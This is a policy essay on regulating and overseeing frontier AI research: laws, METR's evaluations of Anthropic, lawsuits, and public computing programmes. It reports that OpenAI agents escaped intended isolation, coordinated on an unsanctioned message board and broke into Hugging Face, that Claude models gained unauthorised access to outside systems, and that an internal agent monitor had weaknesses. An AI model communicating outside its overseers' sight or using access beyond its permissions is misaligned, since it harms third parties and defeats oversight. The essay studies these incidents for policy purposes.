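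Choosing which step should need a regulator's approval is harder for AI than for medical implants or rockets. Surgeries and launches happen at known times, but an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A regulator that approved only public releases would not have reviewed that evaluation in advance.

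### Laws on frontier AI

Three laws now cover the most capable models, but none of them requires a licence to train one.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duties for models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use, and send the state summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every three months |
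| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with reports to a new state office |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Few, because most duties depend on putting the model on the EU market |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. The public can read these companies' safety frameworks but not the summaries of their internal risk assessments, which are exempt from California's public-records law. SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks, even if the company has broken no other law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX in rent every hour.

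Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most types of incident the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face may therefore not have qualified, unless it came under the category for models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. New York will give companies 72 hours to report.

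The EU exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and generally those used for purely internal purposes that don't affect customers or people's rights. These exemptions matter because a company's best model may be unreleased. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers "Model 2", the company's most capable model in July, which no customer could use. A company that plans to sell a very large model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its training will pass 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission may hear of the model before its release. In July 2026 the EU decided to postpone parts of the AI Act that cover high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but not these duties.

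The US government has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with voluntary standards, including independent audits and protections against models accessing systems they shouldn't. According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, the accord binds its signatories morally but not legally. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

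### What METR learned at Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR see internal records that no law requires it to share with an outside evaluator. The arrangement led to one disclosure before METR finished its main assessment. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August 2026, it found some that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

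METR has also examined Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

Anthropic claimed in its August report that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

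METR based its October review only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's largest project estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and studying data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded in November that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI's help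 with research.

The public evidence for this is a score that combines many benchmarks. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, though other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People who could see only released models would therefore have underestimated the change.

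Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could demand the full report, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

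The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in the private version that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

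METR also could not carry out a planned check of how Anthropic divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, because Anthropic dropped it midway through the project. METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

### How independent are the evaluators?

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information can't be made public because it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what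 they publish and can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are stricter than those for the acceleration study, which began in August and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Future assessments may therefore reveal more, although details of model design could still be important evidence.

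Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR is small and has close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with employees of AI companies. One person on the acceleration study had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR took no payment for the study but used Anthropic's models for free.

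METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is evidence that it can reach unwelcome conclusions, but this doesn't answer the objection that it lacks authority. A bank examiner who finds a serious problem can ask a regulator to fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish its findings. METR has acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises their redactions.

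OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also worked with METR on trial risk assessments. During a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use, but METR had not verified this.

### What investors learn

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). American listed companies must publish audited accounts and regular reports on their finances and main risks. Investors can sue if they lose money because of misleading statements.

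The listing led to an important disclosure before trading began. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the company also had legal reasons to tell investors about something that could affect its business.

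Securities filings are much less useful for following individual projects. Companies must disclose only what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Accountants often start with a threshold of about 5% of profit, although smaller amounts can be material for other reasons. For a company with $100 billion in annual profit, a $1 billion research project is well below that threshold. This helps explain why Alphabet could combine Loon's costs with those of its other ventures. A listed start-up that spent the same amount on its only project would have to tell investors far more.

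### Suing after harm

Courts can award compensation and force a company to hand over internal documents, but usually only after somebody has suffered harm. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case concerns an internal evaluation, so it could show how far companies are liable for research as well as for products.

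Other plaintiffs want to stop the research itself. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), in *Claims Journal*, reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about AI. Neither suit has established that a company broke the law.

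Liability also gives companies an incentive to prevent harm, but the incentive is weak for the largest disasters. Let p be the chance of a disaster and q the chance that a court then holds the company responsible. If D is the damage and W is the most the company can pay, then:

expected liability = p × q × the smaller of D and W

Suppose a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The company can pay at most $1 trillion, and a court has a 50% chance of holding it responsible. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is $500 million. A company that cared only about money would not spend more than $500 million to remove the risk. The FAA addresses part of this problem for rockets by requiring launch companies to show that they can pay for likely damage to other people, usually with insurance.

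Public funding doesn't necessarily make it easier to win compensation, because the US government is immune from many lawsuits over policy decisions, including some about how to run dangerous research.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also pressure companies they buy from. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

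A federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September 2026 to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

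People who think elected governments should decide how their armed forces use technology may see the designation as legitimate public control. Others may see it as punishment of a company for trying to prevent misuse. Either way, the government had considerable power over a frontier AI company even without a law on AI safety, and it used that power to resist limits on a model's use. A government that buys AI for its military has its own interests when it supervises its suppliers.

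### Are a few companies easier to supervise?

Oversight can be cheaper when research is concentrated in a few companies. If every company needs a resident team of six, supervising four companies takes 24 people, while supervising the thirty in the hypothetical start-up field takes 180. A government can also bring together the heads of the leading companies, as Trump did in September, and hope to reach the companies doing most frontier research. Smaller developers might find it easier to avoid attention and harder to pay for safety staff.

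But a few large companies can also be harder to control. They employ many of the experts a regulator would need, and independent advice becomes scarcer as academics move into industry. They can also afford to lobby. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Technology companies opposed it, and the governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Other critics also wanted changes, so lobbying may not explain all of them. Companies sometimes support regulation, as Anthropic did with SB 53.

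Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that people's rights are most at risk when people depend on a service, can't easily replace the supplier, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them, and that a company's size isn't itself the problem. By that test, having few companies would be less worrying if a regulator could inspect them and if researchers had enough public computing power to test models without the companies' help. The case for concentration therefore depends on having a regulator with legal powers and its own experts, which the United States has for rockets but not for frontier AI.

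### Secrecy in government research

Government research can be more secret than company research. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Only a few members of Congress knew its purpose, and Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Companies did much of the work. DuPont, for example, built the reactors that made plutonium.

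The secrecy also hid abuse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent, to study its effects. Most of the patients' names did not become public until the 1990s.

Congress responded to the Manhattan Project's secrecy by creating a committee on atomic energy in 1946 and requiring the new civilian nuclear agency to keep the committee fully informed. This let some elected representatives see information that was still secret from the public, and they had legal powers and control over the budget. METR's researchers similarly see information that the public can't, but they have no legal powers or control over the budget.

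## Public and nonprofit alternatives

Public and nonprofit programmes can offer researchers computing power, money, stable jobs or freedom to choose topics, but none offers all four on the scale of a frontier AI company. Most research doesn't need that scale, although experiments on the largest models do. A rich government could afford some of these experiments if it made them a priority.

### Public computing in the United States

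Many academics are short of computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. To help, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers propose a project, and successful teams get free time on public supercomputers or on systems that companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contribute.

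About 900 research teams and educators took part in the first two and a half years of the NAIRR pilot. One group trained a model to recognise crop pests using 134 million captioned images, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Another is automating the planning of radiotherapy for cervical cancer. These projects show that researchers can put the pilot's computers to good use, but they do not show how much the researchers would have achieved without the pilot.

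The National Science Foundation (NSF) is making the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot permanent; it was due to end in January 2026 (Government Executive (2026)). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with an award of $35 million over five years (Bruch (2026)), which pays for operations and coordination, not research or new computers (GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). A government task force estimated in 2023 that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Congress had not authorised the full version when NSF invited bids to run NAIRR's operations centre in 2025 (FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*).

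Free computing time doesn't automatically reach the researchers with the fewest resources. From 2014 to 2023, about 71% of the users of NSF's older shared computing systems came from the most research-intensive universities. A small college may have nobody to help researchers apply for time or adapt their software to a supercomputer.

### NAIRR and OpenAI compared

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in *The NAIRR Pilot* that the programme's first computers were equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. OpenAI was using about 350 times that capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Summit, an ageing supercomputer that was due to close in October 2024, provided 87.5% of NAIRR's capacity. The other machines were equivalent to about 625 H100s.

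NAIRR projects also had to share the computers with other sciences. CSET calculated that the projects' allocations came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Its figures imply that one H100 performs about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the allocations were worth:

3.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.2 billion seconds ≈ 1.2 million H100-hours

At $2 an hour, that is about $2.4 million of computing. Companies have since added to it. In July 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park donated a million H100-hours (Brooks (2025)), nearly as much as the initial allocation. The programme is small and depends heavily on gifts.

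The table applies these figures to the three hypothetical experiments whose rental costs appeared earlier. The last column assumes that OpenAI used all its chips for the experiment.

| Experiment | H100-hours | Compared with NAIRR's initial allocation | Time on OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study or adapt a small existing model | 5,800 | 0.5% | 12 seconds |
| Train a medium-sized model | 2.2 million | 1.9 times | 75 minutes |
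| Train a very large model | 219 million | About 185 times | 5 days |

Only research that involves training a very large model needs a frontier company's resources. NAIRR's initial allocation could have paid for about 200 studies of small existing models. Training ten medium-sized models a year would cost about $44 million, which a national programme could easily afford.

More chips wouldn't help with every problem. To test a company's unreleased model, outsiders mainly need the company's permission.

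### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, addresses shortages of computing power and data. The Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers, scientific datasets and laboratory instruments so that researchers can use them with AI. The mission's challenges include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, microchips and the design of weapons components.

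More than 15 federal agencies are taking part in the Genesis Mission and have committed more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Skinner, writing for the nonprofit SSTI, instead says that the Department of Energy's first 278 awards alone share up to $5 billion, which would make the average award at most $18 million. The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for using AI to build nuclear facilities faster and more safely, according to the science news magazine Eos (2026).

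The mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. Scientific productivity has no agreed measure, and AI could easily double the number of papers without doubling what scientists learn. The department chose its first projects only in July 2026, so it is too early to judge their results.

It is also unclear how much of the money is new. In *OSTP Vision for Science is a 'Golden Age' for Corporations* (Donovan, 2026), a former White House science official who now works for an advocacy group says the Department of Energy is redirecting money from existing science programmes. Scientists told Donovan that they had to justify every project in terms of Genesis to get funding. If their experience is typical, the mission gives researchers better tools but less freedom to choose their topics.

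Short deadlines can also favour large institutions. The department opened a $293 million Genesis competition in March 2026 and set the first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer point out that such deadlines suit universities that already have teams, partners and administrators in place.

### Public computing in Europe

The EU and its member states share supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That is nearly five times NAIRR's initial capacity but about 1.4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. AI researchers also have to share JUPITER with climate scientists, physicists and others.

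By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that give researchers and start-ups computing time and technical help. It also planned up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. A gigafactory could train a very large model. But the plan relies on private investors, who will want to sell computing time, so academics may get only a small share of that time.

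### Agencies with strong programme managers

Some ideas are too risky for ordinary grants and too far from a product for investors. Programme managers at DARPA, which has a budget of about $4 billion a year, can fund such ideas without a review panel's agreement. They choose the teams and move money away from approaches that aren't working. They usually stay for three to five years.

In 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop medicines based on messenger RNA, seven years before the company used the technology in a Covid-19 vaccine. People remember successes like this more than the many programmes that failed, so a list of successes is weak evidence of how often DARPA's method works.

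Two newer agencies have copied DARPA's model. ARPA-H, which the United States created in 2022 for health research, received about $1.5 billion a year in its first years. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2023 with £800 million. Both are too young for a fair comparison with DARPA. They also lack one of DARPA's advantages, a parent department that can buy what its programmes produce. A new treatment from ARPA-H, for example, still needs a company to make it and insurers to pay for it.

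One ARIA programme has £42 million to find ways to make AI hardware more than 1,000 times cheaper. Even a tenfold reduction would cut the cost of a $438 million training run to about $44 million. Universities could then run more experiments, but they might not catch up with companies, which could buy the same hardware.

### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation is a temporary nonprofit team that builds one tool, dataset or technology and then closes. It addresses a shortage of people at universities, which rely on students and postdocs who leave after a few years. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a White House report, describes projects that need ten to a hundred people, tens of millions of dollars and about five years. These projects are too large for a normal grant, and they are unattractive to investors because their results are often free to use.

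Lean, the language that OpenAI used to check its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, began at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit that started in 2023, now maintains it. A large technology firm therefore paid for the early work before a nonprofit took over, the reverse of the order in Aghion and colleagues' model. However, that model concerns projects that earn their owner a prize, and Lean is free.

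Another such organisation, Forest Neurotech, developed ultrasound devices for the brain. Two of its founders later helped Sam Altman start Merge Labs. Their move could bring the technology to patients sooner, but it also shows that nonprofits, like universities, can lose their leaders to companies.

Closing on schedule also has drawbacks, because staff must find new jobs and someone has to maintain the tools. Most of the money so far has come from philanthropists, who choose the topics. NSF has begun to fund similar independent teams through its X-Labs programme. Kratsios presents the programme as a new model for federal science, but Donovan argues that the main difference between X-Labs and existing national laboratories is that X-Labs are newer.

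### Nonprofit and public model builders

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, builds models that other researchers can study in full. It releases the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models, along with intermediate versions saved during training. Outsiders can check test results against the training data and repeat the training, which most companies' releases don't allow.

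Building a model this open does not require a frontier lab's budget. Ai2 trained its largest OLMo 3 model, released in November 2025, on about 1,000 H100s for roughly eight weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2.7 million, not counting staff or the many smaller experiments beforehand. In 2025 NSF and Nvidia promised Ai2 a combined $152 million over five years to build open models for science, which is what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in a little over a day, on average, in 2026.

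The smaller budget results in a weaker model. Because of OLMo 3's lower score in mathematics, researchers can't use it in place of the best models to study what frontier systems can do. It is more useful for finding out why a model behaves as it does. Nvidia supplies about half of the $152 million, mostly as equipment, so Ai2 isn't independent of companies either.

In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a public AI model that uses open data and respects publishers' licensing terms. Schneier on Security recommends it as an example for other countries because its developers aimed to build a trustworthy model for industry and public administration rather than beat the leading companies.

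### The White House's plan for science

In a report published on 21 July 2026, Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, proposes changing how the US government chooses and funds research. The report's four goals are to put individual scientists before established institutions, change how agencies award grants, set national technical goals, and prepare research for AI. The government spends about $200 billion a year on R&D. Chow (2026), in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*, reports that the plan will redirect billions of dollars, but the plan's summary sets no target for the amount.

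Kratsios argues that corporate R&D spending has grown so much that government should concentrate on work companies will not do, especially research with distant and widely shared benefits. He also argues that scientists spend nearly half their time on administration and that review panels avoid unusual ideas.

Kratsios recommends "golden tickets", which would let a single reviewer get a proposal funded despite a lower average score. For example, if five reviewers each give one proposal 7 out of 10, and another proposal gets two 10s and three 4s, the first wins with an average of 7 to 6.4, although two reviewers thought the second was outstanding. Other recommendations include grants of five years or more, decisions on small grants within a month, and prizes for results.

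The main evidence for funding people instead of projects comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives selected biologists roughly $10 million each over seven years and tolerates early failure. These biologists produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal grants. It's unclear how much of the difference came from their freedom to choose projects, rather than from the size of the grants or the institute's skill in choosing people. Kratsios proposes that agencies test new funding methods by assigning them at random, which would give much better evidence.

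Critics object more to who would control these methods than to the methods themselves. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos that the administration was weakening scientific independence in favour of political appointees. In June the White House budget office had proposed giving these appointees the final say on grants. Jones also said that moving money from universities to individuals could remove research from universities' accountability systems. Many of those individuals would still work at universities, so the effect depends on how agencies write the rules.

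In a later article, Donovan also disputes the premise that science is slowing down, saying the evidence is weak. If science is slowing, it has done so while companies were paying for most R&D, so a larger role for companies is not an obvious cure.

Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist who sat on the National Science Board until the administration dissolved it, said the plan underinvests in fundamental research. Under the budget memo that came with the report, agencies are to raise the share of their money going to such research. An agency could do so and still spend less on it if its total budget fell. If it raised the share from 80% to 100% but lost 53% of its budget, it would spend about 41% less on fundamental research.

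### Proposed cuts, enacted budgets and actual spending

The White House has proposed cutting NSF's budget by 53% in fiscal 2027. According to Eos, it also proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 42%, the US Geological Survey by 37% and NOAA, the weather and ocean agency, by 28%. These are requests, and Congress sets the budgets. For fiscal 2026, the White House asked for a cut of about 57% to NSF, but in January 2026 Congress passed a budget of $8.75 billion, only about 3% less than the year before.

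An approved budget doesn't guarantee that scientists receive the money on time. Eos mentions subsequent "sweeping cuts" to NSF's 2026 budget, and Democrats in Congress accused agencies of cancelling grants midway and delaying others for months. Universities are already admitting fewer PhD students. Donovan cites figures from the Association of American Universities showing that admissions fell by 13% for American students and 17% for foreign students between 2025 and 2026, although applications from Americans rose by 3%.

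The number of grants can also fall when the total budget stays the same. NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants, and the success rate for applicants dropped from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer conclude that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects. Paying for multi-year grants in full in the first year, as the White House wants agencies to do, also reduces the number of new grants.

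Paying multi-year grants in full at the start gives scientists more security in the long run, but those who apply during the change have a much smaller chance of getting a grant. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and makes 100 new five-year grants annually, each paying $200,000 a year. If it switches to paying the full $1 million at the start, the 400 existing grants still cost $80 million in the first year, which leaves enough for only 20 new ones. The number returns to 100 in the fifth year, when the old grants have ended.

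Under the plan, agencies had 90 days to submit action plans, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report* (2026), and had to reflect the guidance in their fiscal 2028 budget requests. Congress will decide how much of the plan to fund.

### Should public research match the companies?

Supporters of matching can point to physics, where governments build particle accelerators that no university could afford alone. Training very large models may likewise be the only way to learn some facts about them. If only companies can train these models, they decide which of those experiments happen and whether anyone else sees the results.

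Taufer and colleagues argue that the federal government cannot and should not compete with private industry. They want it to support the people and problems that large technology companies can't or won't, such as research on learning from little data. They also warn that a single large purchase of chips could leave researchers with computers that are "plentiful but obsolete". The closure of the Summit supercomputer within a year of NAIRR's launch supports that warning.

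Freedom can partly make up for universities' lower pay, as it does in Aghion and colleagues' model. Schneier on Security cites studies in which companies that let researchers publish could hire them for about 20% less than those that didn't. But freedom doesn't provide the computing power for a research question that requires 100,000 chips.

Running one large public computing facility would cost far less than matching a whole company. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.75 billion and provide enough computing for four very large training runs. That many chips is under 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The rent would equal a fifth of NSF's 2026 budget but less than 1% of all federal R&D spending. The facility would be a good investment if Congress paid for it with new money and let outside scientists choose the experiments. Taking the money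 from NSF's other grants would probably do more harm than good, because most researchers don't need anything so large.

### An international public laboratory

Several countries could share the cost. Since at least 2017, researchers have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In the usual version, member governments pay for a large computing centre and permanent staff, and the laboratory publishes most of its work. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated in 2024 that such a laboratory would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. CERN itself costs about $1.5 billion a year.

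The EU has started on a much smaller scale with RAISE, a network launched in November 2025 that pools computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. Its pilot has €107 million in funding. RAISE has no single site and does not try to build frontier models.

One objection to an international AI laboratory is that it could move too slowly. The partners in the ITER fusion project signed their agreement in 2006, about 28 years before the machine's planned start. AI chips last about six years, so a laboratory that moved at that pace would have to replace its computers several times before producing anything. Governments would also find it harder to share a model that could help with cyberattacks than to share CERN's results, which have little immediate commercial or military value.

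Other proposals would keep the laboratory closed. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth suggested that governments confine the most dangerous AI research to a secure, jointly run facility, which he called "the Island". This would avoid publishing dangerous methods, but it would give one institution enormous power. It would also work only if the United States and China both joined and could check that nobody was doing the same research elsewhere.

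A laboratory devoted to safety research would be easier to agree on. Lewis Ho and colleagues noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that such a laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, and that companies might be reluctant to give it access to their systems. Governments could reduce the access problem by making access a condition of selling AI in their countries, which would cost far less than training their own frontier models.
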